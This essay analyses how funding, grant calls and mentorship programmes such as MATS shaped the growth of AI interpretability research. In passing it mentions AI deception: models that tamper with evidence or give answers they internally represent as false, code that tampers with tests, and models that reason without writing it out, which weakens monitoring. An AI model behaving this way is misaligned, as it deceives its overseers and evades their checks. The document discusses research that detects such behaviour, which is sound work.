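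Potts and Segerie both wrote that research on induction heads had led to better model designs. Potts counted this as proof that interpretability produces results, while Segerie saw it as a sign that interpretability might speed up the development of dangerous systems. Neither interpretation shows that the research improved safety.

One of Segerie's preferred alternatives to interpretability, reading the reasoning that AI systems write out, has lost some of its appeal since 2023. He expected that the first dangerous systems would have to write out their reasoning to plan anything complicated. But Lindsey reported in 2026 that a newer Claude model is much better than earlier ones at managing without written reasoning. This weakens the claim that something easier will do the same job as interpretability, though it doesn't make interpretability work.

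### Leaders and grantmakers

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, went further and blamed particular people. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he wrote that attention to the field should depend on its track record, not mainly on the "sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He called the returns on more than a decade of work roughly nonexistent.

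Hendrycks's examples went back to 2015. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that one 70-billion-parameter model used for a single task. When the team slightly changed the task's format, those components explained the model's performance less well. Hendrycks thought such disappointments were likely to continue because a leading model's weights fill terabytes, and he expected that compressing them into a paragraph would lose the rare cases in which accidents happen.

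The track record is a fair basis for criticism, but Hendrycks gave no evidence that Anthropic's leaders or grantmakers had caused the field to grow. He cited no grants or hiring decisions and named no researcher who would otherwise have studied something else. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* had a similar suspicion, that the incentives around Open Philanthropy and Anthropic might be as central a problem as the one Wentworth described. Olah wrote the interpretability section of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, so at least one leading figure in the field had a direct way to influence a grantmaker, but this doesn't show how much research changed as a result.

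Hendrycks also had a rival method to promote. He favoured representation engineering, a method he had helped develop that looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model's behaviour. *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum post about his article, describes him as being from xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. His interest in the outcome doesn't make his examples wrong. Representation engineering also works with a model's internals, so his complaint is about which kind of interpretability deserves support, and representation engineering should be held to the same tests as the methods he criticised.

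Potts was wary of writing off whole areas of research because he had seen several recover. People once considered neural networks a dead end. Such recoveries are a good reason to keep a field alive but a weak one to keep it large, since many ideas stay out of fashion because they don't work.

### Easy problems and stuck ones

The best defence of Bob is that researchers should consider whether they can make progress. Suppose one problem matters ten times as much as another, but a year of work on it is a hundred times less likely to achieve anything. A researcher can then expect to do ten times as much good by choosing the less important problem. Wentworth could reply that this calculation holds only if solving the easier problem helps prevent disaster.

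That reply holds only if people know which problems matter, and the theorists disagree about that. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* noted that the several lists of core problems Wentworth had linked to all differed. The commenter also guessed that researchers had lost about as much by sticking to failing approaches as by choosing easy ones, and pointed to agendas from 2018 that had made little progress since. If so, Alice's decision to leave would be a sign of a healthy field. Another reader thought she might have given up too soon, because the known theoretical objections to her problem did not rule out an imperfect solution that works in practice.

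Theory may also be neglected because it has helped so little with neural networks. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) doubted that mathematical proofs would solve alignment, because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often guided by crude tricks and intuition. He described mechanistic interpretability as probably the most broadly respected direction in the field. On this view, interpretability's popularity reflects a reasonable judgement that people learn about neural networks mainly through experiments.

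Great discoveries often take a long time, as defenders of neglected problems point out. One of Wentworth's readers observed that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. But these examples reflect a selection effect too, since people who spent ten years on a hopeless idea are mostly forgotten. A funder comparing two proposals with no results yet can't easily tell which applicant will make a great discovery.

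The history of AI is also mixed evidence. Another reader recalled that many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and that almost nobody noticed the paper showing how reliably language models improve with size. The most important direction was unpopular, which supports Wentworth. But its critics saw it as a distraction from the real problem of intelligence, and argued against it much as Wentworth argues against easy work in alignment.

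### Telling ease from progress

Researchers can't settle the dispute by counting the people or papers in a field, because rewarding work that is easy to show and rewarding progress can produce the same numbers. They would have to compare the work that was rewarded with a measure of success that the rewards did not depend on.

Casper tried something close to this with a single paper. In May 2024, before Anthropic published its next study of sparse autoencoders, he listed ten things the study might achieve and gave each a probability. In *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024), he judged that it had achieved three, including finding some features relevant to safety, but had not found and removed a harmful behaviour more effectively than other methods could. The list of what it did not achieve is more informative than its score under his rule, –0.74, which means he had expected about 3.7 of the ten and got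 three. That shortfall is small, and everything he had rated more likely than not did happen.

A reader asked whether the paper's demonstrations of steering the model with these features counted as a practical success. Casper said a fair test would require choosing the desired changes in advance and comparing the results with those of existing methods, but Anthropic had chosen its examples after seeing what its features could do. Another reader replied that showing the method worked at all on a large model was valuable, and that independent researchers could not have afforded the experiment. Both points are reasonable, but only Casper's test could show whether the method is useful or just good at producing examples.

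A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of interesting features whether or not the list is useful. Researchers would therefore be expected to keep making them after bad results if the system rewarded work that was easy to show, and to move on if it rewarded progress. Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. This suggests that the system rewarded progress, though one well-funded team can change direction more easily than a newcomer whose only paper is about the abandoned method.

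Funders could make a more direct comparison with their own records. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder renewed 80 of 100 interpretability projects, and that independent judges who didn't know which ones later looked for results that had helped other people's safety work. If they found such results in 40 of the 80 renewed projects and 10 of the 20 others, the success rate would be 50% in both groups, and renewal would have been unrelated to usefulness. If they found them in 40 of the 80 and only 2 of the 20, the rates would be 50% and 10%, and the funder would have been favoring useful work. The comparison would need to allow for the extra time and money that renewed projects received.

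An experiment with longer grants could test whether people like Alice leave too early. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* defended MATS but wanted some researchers to have one or two years of funding without reapplying every six months. A funder could award such grants by lottery among applicants it rated about equally. If the winners made progress on problems that others had abandoned, short grants would be part of the reason those problems were neglected. If they were still stuck after two years, the neglect would look more like good judgement. Either result would be useful only if the researchers published their failures, which several of Wentworth's readers thought researchers did too rarely.

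## Did grant calls change what was studied?

Open Philanthropy published calls for research that included interpretability in late 2021 and early 2025, and its stated preferences changed a great deal in between. It is harder to tell whether the calls changed what researchers studied, because most of the field's growth came from people who received no money from them, and several of those who did were already working on interpretability.

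### From complete understanding to useful tools

Interpretability was one of four directions in Open Philanthropy's 2021 *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, along with measuring risks, improving human feedback, and making AI systems truthful and honest. Applicants could request up to $1 million over two years. They had two to five pages to describe the project, the result they hoped for, and how that result would make AI systems less likely to take power from people. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to use most of the space for the project and the result, but promised to examine the argument about risk critically.

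Olah wrote the requirements for interpretability proposals. He wanted methods that translate a network's parameters into algorithms people can understand, and that can reveal algorithms nobody expected. The methods had to work on standard, widely used networks. He preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a model to a looser account of the whole, but he wanted each method to have a plausible path to understanding a network completely, given enough human effort. He proposed testing for complete understanding by having researchers write a network's parameters by hand from their theory of how it works, without looking at the original. He did not ask applicants to show that their method outperformed a simpler one at any task.

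In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months across 21 research areas. It marked its eight favourite areas with a star and three others with a dagger to show that it would set a high bar for those three. Seven of the areas came under "model transparency", which covers most of what people call interpretability.

| | 2021 call | 2025 call |
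|---|---|---|
| Size of grants | Up to $1 million over two years | Usually $50,000 to $5 million |
| Place of interpretability | 1 of 4 directions | 7 of 21 areas |
| Main aim | Turning parameters into algorithms, with a path to complete understanding | Solving useful, realistic tasks (starred), along with more basic work on features and toy models |
| Main test of a project | Rigour, and whether the method could scale to a whole network | For applied work, a comparison with the best methods that don't use a model's internals |
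| Most popular method of the time | Circuits, recommended as a starting point | Sparse autoencoders, with a preference for alternatives |
| Models designed to be easier to understand | Listed under "other directions" | High bar |
| First step for applicants | A full proposal | A 300-word expression of interest |

The only starred area under model transparency was applications of white-box techniques, which use a model's internals. Open Philanthropy explained that these techniques had found few real-world uses and had rarely outperformed black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a detailed guide to the 21 areas, cites a study in which using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to make a model less biased worked no better than rewording the prompt. The funder wanted applicants to specify a goal and the data and access they could use, then compare their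 method with the best black-box alternative. Casper had asked for a similar test when he judged Anthropic's SAEs.

Open Philanthropy had the same doubt about probes. Researchers had used them to detect false statements, answers to prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and code that tampers with tests, but as far as the funder knew, nobody had yet shown that probes were useful for realistic oversight.

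Open Philanthropy called sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a significant breakthrough but noted that their errors didn't seem to be going away. It asked applicants who wanted to study features to say which weakness of SAEs they meant to address. It also preferred substantially new methods to small changes that improve scores on established measures, because it did not want the field to concentrate on a narrow range of research. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, was therefore trying to move researchers away from their most popular method. This doesn't fit well with Hendrycks's suggestion that interpretability depended on the sentiments of grantmakers close to Anthropic.

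The three research areas marked with daggers fit the critics' account better. One was models designed to be more transparent, which Casper thought the safety community had neglected. The other two were conceptual work about the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Outsiders find all three hard to judge quickly, and Open Philanthropy advised applicants considering several areas to avoid them. A commenter on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, the forum announcement of the call, regretted that so little of the call concerned how to build a system that does what its developer intends.

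However, Open Philanthropy didn't explain the daggers, and a funder may set a high bar for an important problem because it expects many weak proposals. Open Philanthropy also starred one difficult theoretical problem, that of estimating from a model's internals how often the model will misbehave in situations too rare to find by sampling.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not rank areas by importance. One of the funder's programme officers, Jake Mendel, is interested in interpretability and used to be a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The 2025 guide cites his writing on toy models and on how features are arranged inside a network. His background lets him judge technical proposals that a generalist could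 not, but it probably also makes it easier for him to see the promise of work like his own. The next call may draw on a wider group, since MATS fellows who join the team can write sections of future calls after reviewing the literature and consulting outside experts.

### Who received the first grants

Open Philanthropy made the awards from the 2021 call in April 2022. Its page *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* at first put the total at $14,459,002. By May 2025 the total had grown to $16,604,737, according to Good Ventures' page of the same title. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who provide most of Open Philanthropy's money.

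The later page lists 24 recipients, with six under interpretability: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli, Roger Grosse and Yonatan Belinkov, all at universities. That is a quarter of the recipients, about what an even split among the call's four directions would give. Open Philanthropy did not publish individual amounts. If all 24 grants had been equal, about $4.2 million would have gone to interpretability. Under the usual limit of $1 million per project, the six could have received about $6 million at most.

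The latest list leaves out some early recipients. The first version also named Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, apparently under interpretability, and two people in other directions. None of the four had an institution listed, and all four were missing from the version that Open Philanthropy updated in March 2024. Across the three versions, eight of the 28 named recipients (29%) were in interpretability. The interpretability recipients on the latest list are all professors, but some of the interpretability money also went to people working independently.

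At least three of the professors were studying how to interpret neural networks long before the call. In 2017 Bau and colleagues published *Network Dissection*, a method for matching individual neurons to concepts that people recognise. That year Fong also published work on finding the parts of an image that determine a classifier's decision, and Belinkov published research on what translation models learn about word structure. The grants did not bring these researchers into interpretability, though they may have allowed them to hire students or take on larger models.

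Grosse and Ganguli are more likely to have changed direction. Grosse was best known for work on training networks efficiently, and Ganguli for theoretical neuroscience and the mathematics of deep learning. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic published a large study of influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's answer. This was closer to the funder's concerns than his work on training, but it wasn't the reverse-engineering of circuits that Olah had recommended. It is unclear whether the grant, his work with Anthropic or his own interest in safety came first.

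Open Philanthropy could learn more by following up the applicants it narrowly turned down. If they did the same projects with other money, the call mostly made it easier for people to do what they already wanted. If they returned to unrelated research while similar applicants who won grants stayed in interpretability, the money changed what people studied. The comparison would work best for applicants with no earlier interpretability papers, because they had the most room to change.

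The call may have had a greater effect on people who never applied. Open Philanthropy posted Olah's section on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, where newcomers could read it as a list of things to try. One reader wrote that they had started reproducing published results on circuits, and shared links to the code because it had taken them so long to find. In late 2022, an announcement linked to Olah's section when advertising a mechanistic interpretability training programme at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and so did Nanda's guide for beginners. Olah also recommended circuits in his other writing, so his ideas would probably have reached many of these people without the call.

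### Where later money went

Open Philanthropy told applicants in 2021 that it would not renew their grants, though it might invite the best of them to apply for larger ones. The records show that it funded at least one earlier grantee again, giving $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on interpreting large language models. This was less than the maximum in the original call, so it doesn't suggest that successful interpretability researchers could expect their funding to grow rapidly.

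Some later grants paid for teaching as well as research. Open Philanthropy gave the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, led by Atticus Geiger, $737,000 over two years for research, free course materials on mechanistic interpretability and a mentorship programme. Such a grant can influence the choices of future researchers, because students usually begin with the methods their teachers know. Open Philanthropy also paid for a Udemy course on mechanistic interpretability, according to Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development*. Open Philanthropy classed this grant as building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks, so a search of its AI research grants would miss it.

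New organisations also received grants. The grant record *Jessica Rumbelow* lists $195,000 in April 2023 to start an interpretability organisation that would fund long-term research with income from automated tools. Rumbelow founded Leap Labs, which also received $230,000 from Open Philanthropy. According to Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*, Open Philanthropy made this grant mainly on the recommendation of an outside technical adviser. Such advisers can influence a field's direction without appearing in any published call.

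A series of grants can build up a less common kind of interpretability, as happened with Timaeus. It works on developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internal structure forms during training. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) recounts that Timaeus began in August 2023 as a planned six-month project with $143,000. Four Manifund regrantors supported it, including Kidd of MATS. Regrantors are people the platform selects and gives a budget to award as they see fit. Timaeus then received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the technology investor Jaan Tallinn finances, and two grants of about $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025.

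In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, an organisation for rigorous alignment research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Most of this money is unlikely to go to interpretability. But it is the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made, which suggests that the funder wants more than quick, easily judged results.

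*A genealogy of AI safety* itemised $1.04 million for interpretability, but these records show that figure is too low. Open Philanthropy's grants to Leap Labs, Geiger's group and Bau's group for language models total $1.53 million. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists one of the grants to Timaeus at $1,557,000, which brings the sum to about $3.1 million, excluding the 2021 call.

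Interpretability's share of Coefficient Giving's spending can't be worked out from its published totals. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. These figures combine technical safety, security and field-building. An extra $10 million for interpretability, though a large sum for the researchers who received it, would barely change the total.

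Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) imply that it provided more than 70% of the money from the listed AI safety funders in 2025, although the table counts some of that money more than once. The bulletin's estimate for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, is about $3 million. The fund hasn't published a payout report for a long time, so it is hard to say how much of its money went to interpretability.

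Governments have started to pay for alignment research as well. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has announced the first 60 awards from its Alignment Project, which has £27 million from public, charitable and company sources. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists economics, game theory, cryptography and computational complexity among the fields the programme will cover. It does not mention interpretability, though some projects may still use it. The emphasis on theory suggests that the programme could broaden alignment research rather than add to its most popular methods.

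### Schmidt Sciences and the focus on deception

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation financed by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, took a different approach and first paid experts to describe the field's problems. It commissioned *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, which Apollo Research put together on its behalf. Bau, Geiger and Rumbelow, whose work Open Philanthropy had supported, were among the review's authors, so the two funders' preferences are not fully independent. Such overlap is hard to avoid when a funder wants expert advice in a small field.

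In 2026 Schmidt Sciences issued a much narrower call, offering $300,000 to $1 million per project, over one to three years, for methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer models away from it. It defined deception broadly, to include misleading confidence, leaving out relevant information, tampering with evidence and giving answers that a model represents internally as false. As in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, the tools had to outperform methods that don't use a model's weights (its trained parameters). Schmidt Sciences was also interested in negative results showing that ordinary further training consistently works better than steering methods based on interpretability.

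The foundation excluded several kinds of interpretability research, including general-purpose auditing techniques that did not assess deception. Applicants could propose new training objectives for sparse autoencoders only if they tested whether the changes improved monitoring or steering. In 2021, Olah had asked for methods that could find unanticipated problems, but applicants in 2026 had to start with one problem that was already a common concern. A clear target makes success easier to check, but a tool that detects lies may miss other kinds of failure.

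Schmidt Sciences still left some room for unexpected problems. Its interpretability page describes a contest in which one team produces models with deceptive behaviours and another tries to reveal them without knowing in advance what they are. This resembles the auditing game that Olah's team used at OpenAI, though it is limited to deception. The foundation also has a broader programme, which in 2026 offered up to $5 million per project for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI.

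The two funders disagreed somewhat about how well existing tools worked. Open Philanthropy found no evidence that probes were useful for realistic oversight. About a year later, Schmidt Sciences called supervised probing the best current method for detecting deceptive behaviour. Both could be right, since the best available detector may still be too unreliable to use. Schmidt Sciences acknowledged that nobody had a universal detector of deception.

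The call is probably too recent to have changed the published literature much, because applications closed on 26 May 2026 and the foundation planned to announce decisions that summer. Researchers could also satisfy its rules without changing their plans much. Someone who wants to improve sparse autoencoders could keep most of her project and add an experiment on deception at the end. To tell whether the call changed what she studied, a reviewer would have to look at how she spent her time and computing budget, since the title and abstract would mention deception either way.

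### Other causes of the growth

The grants from the 2021 call were too few to have produced the growth directly. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 176 more interpretability preprints in 2024 than in 2022. To produce that increase themselves, the eight named grantees would have had to publish an average of 22 more preprints each in 2024 than in 2022. Their students, tools and ideas could have influenced many more papers, but that influence is much harder to separate from other causes.

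The attention that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably increased interest in every kind of AI safety research. Companies also began to release the weights of more capable language models. This should have helped interpretability especially, because researchers can test a model's answers through a company's website but need its weights to study its activations. However, interpretability preprints grew no faster than AI safety preprints as a whole between 2022 and 2025, so a general rise in interest in AI safety is enough to explain the overall growth of interpretability. Grants for interpretability could still have mattered if the field would otherwise have grown more slowly than other safety research.

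The yearly figures make it more plausible that some causes were specific to interpretability. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, AI safety preprints roughly doubled while interpretability preprints rose by about half. Interpretability caught up in 2025, when its count grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.7-fold for safety research as a whole. By then, researchers had far better models to study. In 2021, Open Philanthropy had suggested GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J as publicly available language models. Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023, and Google released its first Gemma models in 2024.

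Open Philanthropy's spending does not follow the same pattern. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) found that its technical safety grants, excluding evaluations, fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The analysis is rough because its author sorted the grants in a few hours, mostly by name, and included only those that Open Philanthropy had classed under risks from advanced AI. Even so, the fall is large enough that interpretability research should have slowed afterwards if it depended on this money, but it grew faster in 2025.

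Two-year grants from 2022 and 2023 could account for some of the later papers. The 2025 call can explain few of them, because applications closed in April and Open Philanthropy aimed to decide about two months after receiving a full proposal. Researchers also did not need the call to persuade them that interpretability should compete with simpler methods. Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, while the call was still open, because of its own experiments. The funder and the researchers were probably responding to the same disappointing results.

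A shortage of good projects also limited what Open Philanthropy could do. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, said that a lack of staff had hurt its grantmaking. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. A funder in that position depends heavily on researchers' ideas, so its grants will tend to follow the field's interests.

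Free tools made interpretability easier to enter, and small grants paid for some of them. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) describes grants of $2,500 to Neuronpedia and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, both in July 2023. Neuronpedia began as a game and became a free platform for interpretability research that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Bloom released SAE Lens, a software library for working with sparse autoencoders, and worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a large public collection of these autoencoders. Without such tools, a newcomer would have to train a sparse autoencoder before studying its features.

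These two grants, $27,500 in total, may have influenced what newcomers studied more than much larger grants to established professors did. If so, they steered people towards sparse autoencoders, which Open Philanthropy considered overstudied by 2025. But Manifund was raising money when it listed these successes, and it chose them after seeing how they turned out. Bloom had already been working as an independent researcher for six months, so the grant may have kept him in interpretability longer without changing what he worked on.

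Investors are now a large source of money for interpretability. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that Goodfire, a company that uses interpretability to design models and make scientific discoveries, raised $150 million in one round, about nine times what Open Philanthropy awarded through the 2021 call. The investment came too late to explain the growth up to 2025, but it gives researchers an alternative if their work does not fit what foundations want. Eric Schmidt was among the investors, so he now supports interpretability through both a foundation that wants tools for detecting deception and a company that needs customers.

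## Did mentorship programmes multiply one direction?

Some of the philanthropic money for interpretability reached newcomers through fellowships, where mentors rather than funders set the topics. But in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, MATS acknowledged that the number of places it could offer depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for that cohort's mentors. Open Philanthropy was one of those funders, so its opinion of the mentors could affect the mix of research even when it published no call for proposals.

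MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021-22 and had about 446 alumni by early 2026. Fellows work full time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks, and many then continue for another 6 to 12 months. For summer 2026, MATS planned its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. A programme of this size can spread a research direction if its fellows teach it to others.

### How a mentor's topic spreads

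For MATS's winter 2024-25 programme, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have 80 places. MATS calls its solution a "chain of trust", in which advisers help choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their own projects. Twelve advisers rated the would-be mentors out of 10. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more, and picked some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied.

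A programme's choice of mentors limits what its fellows can work on, because a fellow who arrives undecided can pick only an agenda that one of the mentors can supervise. In winter 2023-24, mentors most often shaped their fellows' projects without dictating them, though some assigned a topic or offered a list.

Applicants also commit to a direction before anyone accepts them. That winter, Nanda asked his applicants to spend about 10 hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Another mentor, David Dalrymple, asked his for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines random change with sudden jumps. Few people would be well prepared for both tests, so each mentor tended to receive applicants who already knew something about his field.

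Successful fellows can later become mentors or advisers. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research are both MATS alumni. Hoogland was a mentor in winter 2023-24, and Hobbhahn was one of the 12 advisers a year later. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told The Cognitive Revolution that the advisers' ratings are the main factor in determining the mix of research.

Six of the 12 advisers worked on interpretability, including Nanda and Lee Sharkey, who had both been mentors. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. But an adviser with no conflict can still overrate the kind of work she knows best. One reader complained that MATS had published too little about its advisers for outsiders to check the process, and MATS later named the ten who agreed to be named.

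### Neel Nanda's stream

One mentor can have far more influence than a count of mentors suggests. Nanda reported in 2025 that he had mentored about 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences. The two paper counts may overlap. By 2026 he had worked with about 60 MATS fellows, equal to roughly 13% of the programme's alumni at the start of that year.

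Nanda's stream starts with a training phase, which most other streams don't have. In winter 2023-24 he accepted 30 people into a month of online training. They watched him do research live, read well-known papers on circuits, superposition and sparse autoencoders, and discussed whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all. They then worked in pairs on a two-week research sprint, and Nanda chose 10 of them to continue, mainly based on those sprints. By 2025 he was planning to take about 32 people into the first phase and 8 into the second, where each pair would get an hour and a half of his time a week.

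A two-week sprint favours problems that give a result in two weeks. Wentworth's Bob would probably do well in it, while Alice, who needed months to understand why her problem was hard, would have little to present. Nanda does try to reward more than a neat result, including scepticism and evidence against an applicant's own hypothesis. He also says he cares more about good research than publication, though nearly all his recent fellows have published at a leading conference.

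Arthur Conmy, a former fellow in Nanda's stream who now works for him at Google DeepMind, already runs his own MATS stream and interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda has no room for. Large streams therefore have a compounding advantage. If one fellow in ten later becomes a mentor, a mentor who has taught 60 people will have six successors, and one who has taught 10 will have one.

The successors don't necessarily copy the methods their mentor once taught. In 2024, when sparse autoencoders were most popular, Nanda's fellows were working on them too. MATS lists three papers on sparse autoencoders from its summer 2024 cohort, two written with Nanda and one with Sharkey. One introduced an autoencoder that can use more features for some inputs than for others. Another tested whether removing features removed the concepts they were supposed to represent.

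By 2026 Nanda was asking fellows to start from a safety problem and use whatever method suited it, including reading a model's written reasoning. Conmy's stream tests interpretability techniques on safety problems and can compare them with simpler baselines. Open Philanthropy had asked for much the same comparison in its 2025 call, but a mentor can insist on it every week during a project. When a popular mentor changes his mind, the next cohort changes direction too, though people he taught earlier may continue with the older methods.

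### The winter of 2023-24

The fifth MATS cohort had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, though a fuller list in the same retrospective includes 23 mentors. Interpretability featured in 52% of the final presentations and filled the first day of the two-day symposium. In his comments on the retrospective, Kidd put the share of fellows' research on interpretability at 44%. The difference may be because a talk can feature interpretability without being mainly about it.

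The cohort was heavily weighted towards interpretability, but its members did not all work in the same tradition. More than a quarter of the interpretability talks were not about mechanistic interpretability, and the mentors included Casper and Hoogland, who works on developmental interpretability. Nanda supervised 10 of the roughly 28 people working on interpretability.

At the end of MATS's winter programme, more than 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most common obstacle. Fewer fellows named it than at the start, whereas the number had risen during the previous summer's programme. MATS took this as a sign that the winter fellows had concentrated on publishable projects and spent less time changing direction or doing work they could not publish.

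In this account, fellows chose projects partly for their chances of publication, which supports the view that the system rewarded work that was easy to show. MATS presented this as an improvement, and it may have been one, because ten weeks is a short time and a fellow who finishes something will probably learn more than one who changes projects every fortnight. But the pressure to publish would also discourage fellows from starting on a problem that might produce nothing for a year.

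MATS also made fellows explain why their work mattered. Halfway through, each had to submit a research plan, which MATS alumni marked out of 100. They gave up to 20 points for the danger the project addressed, 40 for the argument that it would reduce that danger, and 40 for the planned work and its outputs. The median mark was 76. A fellow could not get a high mark just by proposing a tidy experiment, although a well-written argument can still be wrong and the graders had come through the same programme.

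These marks, the mentor's endorsement and whether the fellow had found outside funding helped determine who could stay for the extension. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied (72%), and the Long-Term Future Fund supported 30 of the 42 who applied to it (71%). By comparison, 15% of applicants had got into the main programme. If selection favoured interpretability in this cohort, it probably did so mostly at entry, when MATS allocated places to mentors and mentors chose among applicants.

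### Cutting interpretability's share

The shares below show how far MATS carried out its plan to move places away from mechanistic interpretability. They come from Kidd's comments on the retrospective, MATS's account of how it selected mentors, and Kidd's interview. For summer 2025, MATS (2025) gives the cohort's size but no breakdown by topic.

| Cohort | Fellows | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control | What the shares measure |
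|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 44% | 18% | 17% | Fellows' research |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 35% | 17% | 27% | MATS's plan before the cohort began |
| Winter 2024-25 | 77 | 23% | 22% | 31% | Fellows, by their mentor's track |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | – | – | – | – |
| Winter 2026 | – | 26% | 27% | 18% | Kidd's approximate figures, for mentors or fellows |
| Summer 2026 | 120 (planned) | – | – | – | – |

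The first reduction was smaller than it seems, because the programme was growing. If MATS met its plan for summer 2024, just over 30 fellows worked on interpretability, slightly more than the previous winter. By one mentor's count, the number of mentors working on interpretability rose from about 8 of 23 to 11 of 39 that summer, though their share fell from 35% to 28%.

The second reduction was real in absolute terms too. Only 18 fellows had interpretability mentors in winter 2024-25. MATS says that it rebalanced this cohort deliberately, and the figures for mentors support this:

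| Track, winter 2024-25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Accepted as a share of applicants | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 2.6 |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 2.1 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 1.3 |
| Agency (how AI agents behave and cooperate) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 1.7 |

Interpretability had the most mentor applicants and the lowest acceptance rate, even though half of the advisers worked on it. Lower ratings or a deliberate limit could explain this, but MATS did not publish the ratings that would show which. Accepted interpretability mentors received more fellows each than mentors in any other track, so interpretability had 18% of the mentors but 23% of the fellows.

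The fall from 44% to 23% probably exaggerates the change, because the earlier figure describes what fellows studied and the later one describes their mentors' main field. A fellow whose mentor works on control may still train probes. In 2026, for example, a large group of mentors from several organisations offered projects on model internals, control and oversight within one stream.

Interpretability's share then stopped shrinking. Kidd put it at about 26% for the programme running in early 2026. He had been asked about mentors, so the right comparison may be with 18% of mentors a year earlier, but the share had risen even if he meant fellows. Oversight and control had dropped from 31% to 18%. Even with a constant share, interpretability would have gained people as the programme grew, since 26% of a 120-person cohort is about 31 fellows, more than in winter 2023-24.

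Later shares will be harder to follow because MATS has reorganised its tracks. Interpretability is now in an "empirical" track, defined by its use of machine-learning experiments, alongside control, oversight and evaluations. Kidd said the new tracks reflect the kind of work people do, and the kind of person who does it, more than their theory of how the work will help. The change probably makes it easier for applicants who like experiments but have no firm view about safety to move between interpretability and the other areas in the track. The autumn 2026 programme also added tracks for biosecurity and for founding organisations.

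### What alumni gained

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these respondents, 49% were working on AI alignment or control in a job or internship, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since the programme, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Nearly two-thirds of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

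About 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after MATS. The most common publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers; 45% of respondents had written one. Fellows in these early cohorts therefore often published without needing a conference reviewer's approval. Most respondents (78%) thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, though that figure combines two different levels of confidence.

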